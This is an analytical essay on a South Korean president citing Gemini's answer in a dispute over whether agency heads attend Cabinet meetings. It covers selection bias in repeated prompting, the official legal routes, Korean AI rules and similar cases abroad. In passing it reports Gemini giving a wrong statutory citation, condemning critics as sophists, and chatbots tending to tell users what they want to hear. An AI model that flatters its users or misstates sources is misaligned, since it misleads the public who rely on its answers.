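If 30% of Gemini's replies to a question support the president, someone who asks it five times independently has an 83% chance of getting at least one supportive reply (1 - 0.7^5).

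A posted reply is weaker evidence of how often the chatbot supports the president if he asked several times and chose which answer to post. For example, 70% of replies to one question might support him, but only 30% of replies to another. If he asks each question once and posts the reply, a supportive post is 2.3 times as likely for the first question (70% against 30%). If he asks each five times and posts the most supportive reply, it is only 1.2 times as likely (99.8% against 83%), so the post barely helps readers tell the two questions apart.

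Nothing shows that Lee or his critics did this, but the same selection can happen unintentionally. If five politicians each ask once, change nothing, and publish the reply only if they like it, there is still an 83% chance that the public sees at least one answer from the 30% minority.

### A sounder way to ask

Someone who wants to use Gemini's answer in a public argument could make it much more informative by taking a few steps.

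1. **Publish the prompt.** This should include any pasted text and earlier messages, the version of Gemini, and whether web search and memory were on. Other people can then repeat the question.
2. **Word it neutrally.** One possible wording is: "Under South Korean law, must the heads of the SCIA and the Prosecution Service sit in on Cabinet meetings, may they, or are they barred? Quote the provision for each point." Whether they should attend is a separate question. It also helps to ask Gemini to challenge any false assumption in the prompt.
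3. **Repeat it.** Each attempt needs a new conversation with memory off, and the user should report all the results. If the true share of supportive replies is 30%, 20 attempts give an estimate that is usually within about 20 percentage points, and 100 attempts narrow that to about 9.
4. **Ask for both sides.** A request for the strongest case for and against attendance makes it harder for one early word to decide the whole answer. The user should also swap the order of the two sides in some attempts, in case the order matters.
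5. **Check the cited articles.** Repetition cannot catch an error that Gemini makes every time, as it did on four of the 30 contract questions. South Korea's legislation ministry publishes the country's laws online for free.

For the legal question, the last step does most of the work, because Article 8 of the Cabinet Meeting Regulation settles it.

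## Whether a chatbot's answer can justify state policy

Many of Lee's critics thought a president should not defend a policy by quoting a chatbot. They would have objected to his post even if Gemini had cited every article correctly and given the same answer every time. This objection is separate from the issue of Cabinet attendance, because someone can support the invitations and still think Lee defended them badly.

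### The objections to citing Gemini

The most serious objection appeared in Segye Ilbo on the evening of 21 October. The newspaper reported complaints that Lee had gone beyond consulting AI to review a policy or find information. They said he had answered his critics with a private company's AI, instead of an official legal review or an authoritative interpretation, in a legal dispute over investigators' independence and the president's power to supervise them. The paper's editorial that night also mentioned his use of AI in its headline.

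The difference matters mainly because somebody is responsible for an official opinion. A government lawyer who signs one has to explain the reasoning and defend or correct it when someone finds a mistake. Nobody signed Gemini's answer, which cited Article 12(4) of the Government Organization Act for a guarantee the article does not contain. The reports of Lee's defence the next day mention no correction.

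Gemini's ownership by a private company is a weaker objection. Nothing suggests that Google's business interests affected this answer, though a president might hesitate to treat Gemini as a neutral judge because the South Korean government regulates those interests. A state-run chatbot would be an even less convincing judge of the president's powers.

Yoo Seong-min, the former PPP lawmaker, thought Lee should not have asked Gemini at all. He was quoted as saying it was "not normal" for a president from the legal profession to ask an AI such a question. Yoo joked that Gemini might soon get its own seat at Cabinet meetings.

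Lawyers check statutes all the time, so legal training is a poor reason not to look something up. Lee seems to have given two wrong article numbers when he argued from memory or notes on 13 October. But his training does count against him, because a lawyer knows to check an article's text before citing it. Few people without that training would open the Government Organization Act to see whether Article 12(4), which is only one sentence long, matches Gemini's description.

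Lee Ki-in of the Reform Party saw the post as a sign that the president lacked good advisers. According to iNews24, he called it "copy-paste" government and asked whether Gemini's answer was the president's only basis for his judgement. He suggested that the president must have few aides willing to criticise him if he used a chatbot's answer to lecture people worried about neutrality.

The post alone does not show whom President Lee consulted. His office explained his legal position the next morning, so he evidently had people who knew it. But the citation error gives Lee Ki-in some support, because it suggests that no lawyer checked the answer against the statute before the president posted it. An aide with the text of the Act could have done so in a few minutes.

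Lee Ki-in also complained that the president had asked Gemini about something so basic that he should have known it. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint in Segye Ilbo, because a question that basic would not need an official legal review. If the dispute does need one, asking for help was reasonable and the mistake was asking a chatbot. This second view is closer to the truth, because the rule on who may attend is easy to find but the claim about the constitution is hard to establish.

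Lee Jun-seok, a former leader of the same party, made the joke that spread furthest abroad. Yi quotes him asking why the country should not "just replace the president with Gemini" if President Lee was going to govern by asking it. In Segye Ilbo's version, he added that Gemini would be an upgrade because it had no trials, no criminal record and no habit of swearing. He also pointed out that President Lee had scolded Gemini only months earlier for sometimes giving odd answers.

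The joke exaggerates what Lee did. Almost ten months before the post, he had already ordered agency heads to attend, so Gemini did not choose the policy. The reminder about the scolding is a stronger criticism, because someone who knows that a chatbot sometimes answers badly has a reason to check its answer before telling millions of people that his critics are defying the constitution.

### The critics' own use of Gemini

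Several politicians who objected to the method also used it. Kim Jae-won played about three minutes of his spoken conversation with Gemini at the PPP leadership meeting, Wikitree reports. He had asked Gemini whether it should be president if Lee was going to run the country by asking it questions, and it replied that an AI cannot govern. Kim told his colleagues that Gemini seemed to be calling Lee's claim nonsense, which is a much stronger statement than that reply supports.

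Kim could say he was only showing how silly the method was. That is a fair way to attack it, since getting a contrary answer within a day shows that the original answer settles little. But it works only if he doesn't then treat the contrary answer as evidence.

Na Kyung-won did treat hers that way, at least in part. On SBS radio on 22 October, according to Wikitree, she cited Gemini's answer that the SCIA chief's attendance was inappropriate, violated constitutional values and was grounds for impeachment. Other reports describe her answer as a much milder warning about neutrality. In the same interview she said that AI adapts its answers to the leanings of the person asking, which would also apply to the answer she cited.

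Lee, who had earlier cited Gemini himself, wrote that day that giving up supervision of the SCIA would be an impeachable offence. A lawmaker cited Gemini to say that the president could face impeachment for inviting an official. Neither claim fits the law well, since the Cabinet Meeting Regulation allows the invitation but does not require it.

### The defence of 22 October

Sung Ki-hong, Lee's public relations secretary, told reporters that morning that the president had used AI to check facts, not to ask how to run the country, Financial News reported. Sung said the heading "I asked Gemini" meant that the relevant rules were so clear that even an AI would confirm them. According to iNews24, he said the post was meant to remind people of those rules.

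Sung also denied that the post showed Lee relying on AI to govern, since Lee had made the same argument on 13 October. Sung called the argument Lee's own conviction and philosophy, as 박 reports, and stressed that Lee had voiced it on a live broadcast, according to Wikitree. Sung said Lee had asked Gemini about the constitution and the statutes and had then given his own view of them.

Lee defended himself in a post on X the same day, which iNews24 reported that afternoon. He wrote that the constitution and the Government Organization Act place all agencies that belong to ministries, "whether the Prosecution Service, the weather agency or the fire agency", under the direction of the president and prime minister. He added that abandoning that supervision would be the crime of dereliction of duty and grounds for impeachment.

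He then asked whether his critics would rather he supervised the SCIA behind closed doors than in a public meeting. He called it illogical to think that exempting an agency from public meetings would make it neutral. He wrote that he already knew the answer and had quoted Gemini so that people would feel how poor the criticism was and how far it departed from basic logic and facts.

Sung said Lee used Gemini to check legal provisions, but Lee described using it rhetorically, to embarrass his opponents with the AI's agreement. He could have had both aims, but his own explanation fits the timing better. He had read Article 11 aloud on 13 October, so he hardly needed to learn about it from Gemini eight days later.

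Both accounts answer the charge that Gemini was governing the country. The policy came first, Lee had defended it in public before the post, and he would presumably have kept it if Gemini had disagreed. They are less effective against the charge in Segye Ilbo, which was about how Lee justified the policy to the public, not how he decided on it.

### Whether the post was a factual check

Anyone can check what Article 11 provides by reading it. Calling the critics' demand unconstitutional is an interpretation, and lawyers reading the same text can disagree about it. The terms "sophistry" and "dangerous idea" are even harder to check against facts, because they condemn the people making the argument.

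In a partial reply to this, a Cheong Wa Dae official told reporters that the post had not copied Gemini's answer wholesale and that calling the objections unconstitutional was Lee's own judgement, Wikitree reports. If so, Lee took the rules from Gemini but reached the main verdict himself, much as Sung described.

It would also mean that the post misled the readers and reporters who thought the verdict was Gemini's. Lee could have avoided the confusion by putting Gemini's words in quotation marks.

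The official's account, as reported, covers only that phrase. 이 and Insight both attribute the "sophistry" line to Gemini's answer, and no outlet has reported a denial from Cheong Wa Dae. So Gemini's answer seems to have included a judgement of the critics, even if Lee wrote the opening line himself. That goes beyond looking up the law, whatever the user asked for.

Sung's defence therefore works for the rules on executive power and supervision, which Gemini mostly got right. It fails for the rule on attendance, where the check produced a wrong citation, and it does not apply to the insults in the post.

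### Three uses of a chatbot

The argument over Lee's post is easier to follow if the ways an official might use Gemini are kept apart.

| Use | What the official wants from the chatbot | How others can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a source | The right article and its wording | Read the article |
| Forming a judgement | Arguments for and against, including ones the official missed | Examine the arguments |
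| Lending authority to a judgement already made | Agreement | Ask again, and see whether it still agrees |

Finding a source is the easiest use to defend, because the official can then rely on the text instead of the chatbot. Lee would not have drawn an editorial for linking to a decree. If Gemini finds Article 8 of the Cabinet Meeting Regulation and Lee quotes it, it doesn't matter how he found it.

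Even this use needs care with recent Korean politics. In 2025, economist.co.kr's *Still Yoon Seok-yeol's Government?* described a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly described former president Yoon as still in power. It continued to describe Lee as the opposition leader even after the tester told it that Lee had won the 2025 election. Google has since replaced that model, and newer ones probably make this mistake less often. The example still shows why an official should open the source, particularly for agencies that were less than three weeks old when Lee asked about them.

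Using a chatbot to form a judgement is riskier, but it can improve a decision. If Lee had asked Gemini for the strongest case against his policy before the first Cabinet meeting in October, the answer might well have included the problem of his own trials, and he could have excused the head of the Prosecution Service from attending. He would still have been responsible for weighing the arguments. The danger is that an official accepts a fluent answer without weighing them, especially since chatbots tend to agree with their users.

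Lee's explanation puts his post mainly in the last category. He had already reached his conclusion and wanted to show the public that an AI had reached it too. Reliability matters most in this category because the chatbot's agreement is meant to persuade people. That agreement is good evidence only if Gemini would probably have answered differently had Lee been wrong. Gemini has given contrary answers to the same question, so there is little reason to believe it would have.

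Politicians also seek out professors who agree with them, and a president who asked five constitutional scholars and quoted the friendliest one would deserve similar criticism. But journalists can call the professor to find out what the president's office asked and whether the word "unconstitutional" was meant literally. A professor who exaggerates for a politician also risks losing the respect of colleagues. Gemini has no such reputation to lose, and a reporter who asks it the same questions starts a new conversation that may go differently.

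Lee deserves some credit for telling readers he had used Gemini, which he did not have to do. If he had pasted the same paragraphs without the heading, the press would probably have treated them as a combative legal argument by a lawyer. If politicians are ridiculed only when they disclose that they used a chatbot, others will learn not to disclose it. Critics who want to avoid that should criticize the unchecked verdict, which would have been just as wrong without the heading.

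### Official ways to get a legal answer

The formal route is to request an official interpretation under Article 40 of the General Act on Public Administration. If the question reaches the Ministry of Government Legislation, the ministry sends contested points to a committee that includes outside experts. It publishes its interpretations, which agencies normally follow but which do not bind the courts.

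Lee would have done better to ask whether Article 8 of the Cabinet Meeting Regulation lets him have the heads of the SCIA and the Prosecution Service sit in on meetings regularly. If an institution had published an opinion saying that it does, he would have had most of what he needed. The opinion would also have included reasons that opponents could challenge individually, and the institution would have been accountable for them.

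A formal interpretation can take weeks, and Lee wanted to reply the morning after a Cabinet meeting. But the practice began in January, so his government had had nine months to request one.

A more important limit of this route is that Article 40 covers acts and decrees, not the constitution. The legislation ministry could have confirmed that Lee may invite the agency heads, but it had no authority to rule that his critics' position was unconstitutional. Only the Constitutional Court could do that, and it had no case before it. Lee therefore used Gemini for the claim on which he could get no quick official answer. The lack of one may help explain the appeal of a chatbot, which can produce an answer to any question, but it was also a good reason to leave the claim out.

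Lee could also have sought less formal help by asking the justice minister or the lawyers in his own office for a short memo and publishing it under its writer's name. Critics would have discounted the memo because its writer worked for him. Still, a government lawyer would have been unlikely to sign a sentence calling People's Solidarity's concern a dangerous idea.

### South Korea's rules on AI in government

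South Korea has new laws and plans for AI, but the main ones do not stop a president from posting a chatbot's answer.

The AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence, took effect on 22 January 2026. Its main duties fall on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services built on it. They must tell users when a service relies on generative AI and label what it produces. Stricter duties apply to "high-impact" systems, including some that public bodies use to decide who qualifies for a public service. Lee asked his question as an ordinary user of Google's chatbot, so the labelling duty was Google's. His heading gave readers roughly the same information as a label would have.

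An older rule, Article 20 of the General Act on Public Administration, is closer to the critics' worry about handing decisions to a machine. It allows an agency to issue decisions through a fully automated system, including one that uses AI, only where a statute provides for it, and it excludes decisions that involve discretion. An official therefore cannot let software alone decide whether to grant a permit if the law leaves room for judgement.

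This rule doesn't cover Lee's post either. It applies to decisions addressed to people outside the government, such as permits and fines, and Lee made the decision about attendance himself. Its reasoning is still relevant because it reflects an assumption in South Korean law that a human must be accountable for discretionary decisions, and inviting an agency head to a Cabinet meeting is highly discretionary.

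Guidance for officials has concentrated on security and accuracy. In 2023 the National Intelligence Service issued guidance on ChatGPT and similar tools that asked staff at public bodies not to enter non-public or personal information and to verify the answers. A question about published statutes would have raised no secrecy problem. Pasting in internal material might have, but nothing suggests that Lee did so. His post fell short of the advice to verify answers.

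The government's plans for 2026 push officials to use more AI. The AI action plan for 2026–2028, which the National AI Strategy Committee and the science ministry issued in February, lists the public sector among its twelve strategic areas. Ministries have chief AI officers of vice-ministerial rank, and the president's senior secretary for AI chairs their council. The plan's summary sets the goal of making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers but gives no rule for officials who want to quote a chatbot in a political argument.

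Lee posted on his own X account, and rules for civil servants and agency systems do not obviously apply to a politician's account, even when he uses it to defend government policy. He could close this gap without a new law by telling his office to check and publish the prompt whenever it cites an AI answer.

### Politicians and a judge who used ChatGPT

Other public figures had got into trouble over chatbots before Lee did. Three cases show that what the person used the answer for matters a great deal.

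In August 2025, Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the business newspaper Dagens industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He asked them what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. He volunteered this in the interview and did not publish any of the answers.

Researchers and newspapers criticised Kristersson for using chatbots. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, warned that relying on AI for simple things could lead to overconfidence in it, and told Dagens Nyheter that "we didn't vote for ChatGPT". A columnist at Aftonbladet objected that chatbots tend to write what the user seems to want to read. Others worried about sensitive information. Kristersson's spokesman replied that no security-sensitive material went into the chatbots and that the prime minister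 used them only for a rough idea.

The Swedish case involved using AI to form judgements. Asking for the opposite view is a sensible precaution, and the reports mention none as good in Lee's question. But the Swedish public could not know which policies the answers had influenced, while Lee's critics at least had a text they could dispute.

In March 2025, New Scientist published questions that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT, along with its answers. He had asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would help him reach a wide audience, and what terms such as "quantum" and "antimatter" meant.

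Kyle had mentioned in an interview that he used ChatGPT, so the magazine requested his records under the Freedom of Information Act. His department refused a request covering both his personal and official use, then released the official records when the magazine narrowed it. The department said his use of the tool did not replace the advice he regularly received from officials. Some people mocked the podcast question, but he stayed in his job.

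Most of Kyle's questions look like background research. The one about slow adoption touched on policy, since his department was responsible for AI, but he did not cite the answer to defend a decision. His case is more useful to the Korean dispute for what it shows about access, because Britain treated a minister's official prompts as government records that the public could request. South Korea has a similar law, the Official Information Disclosure Act, under which a journalist could request Lee's prompt. Cheong Wa Dae might reply that Lee used a personal account and that it has no copy, so a request would test whether the Korean law covers such prompts.

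The closest parallel is a court ruling from January 2023. Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, ruled that a health insurer had to cover the costs of an autistic boy's treatment without charging his family fees. His judgment included several questions he had put to ChatGPT, with its answers. In one, he asked whether an autistic minor was exempt from paying fees for therapy, and ChatGPT answered that he was.

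Lawyers around the world argued over the judgment, and Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in 2024. It found that Padilla had not violated the parties' right to due process, because he had reached his decision before using ChatGPT. But it said that AI must not replace a judge's own reasoning, and that judges should disclose their use of such tools and check the results. It also asked the body that runs the judiciary to draw up guidelines, which came out at the end of that year.

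Much like Lee, Padilla reached a legal conclusion, asked a commercial chatbot about the law, and published the answers in support. The Colombian court accepted a version of the defence Sung gave on 22 October, that the decision was made before he consulted the chatbot. Its reasoning suggests that this defence is a good answer to the charge that a machine made the decision. It does not excuse someone from checking what the machine wrote, which the court also asked for.

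The cases also differ in ways unfavourable to Lee. A losing party can appeal against a judgment and have a higher court look at its reasons, but nobody can appeal against a post on X. Padilla's questions appeared alongside the answers, while Lee's question remains unpublished. ChatGPT's answer in Cartagena was about a child's entitlement to treatment and, unlike Gemini's, did not accuse anyone of sophistry.

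### Whether Lee's post was unprecedented

Sung disputed press reports that called it unprecedented for a president to present an AI's answer as the basis for running the country. He objected mainly to the part about running the country, and he was right about that, since the policy did not come from Gemini. Whether the post was unprecedented in other respects depends on how narrowly one describes it.

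Other leaders had used chatbots in office before Lee. Kristersson had admitted to it more than a year earlier. In South Korea, Lee's predecessor Yoon told officials in January 2023 that he had obtained a New Year's address written by ChatGPT and was impressed by it, and he encouraged them to use the technology. Another public official, Padilla, had published a chatbot's answer in 2023 to support a legal conclusion, as Lee later did.

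Unlike in these cases, Lee, a serving head of state, published an AI-written attack on his domestic critics during a dispute about his own powers. Kristersson and Kyle did not use ChatGPT's answers against opponents, and Padilla had no political opponents to answer. None of the three claimed that people who disagreed were defying the constitution.

Four examples cannot prove that no other leader had done the same thing, and politicians have had good chatbots for only about four years. The word "unprecedented" means even less in South Korea, which has elected only one president since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so almost anything a president does with a chatbot will be a first for a while.
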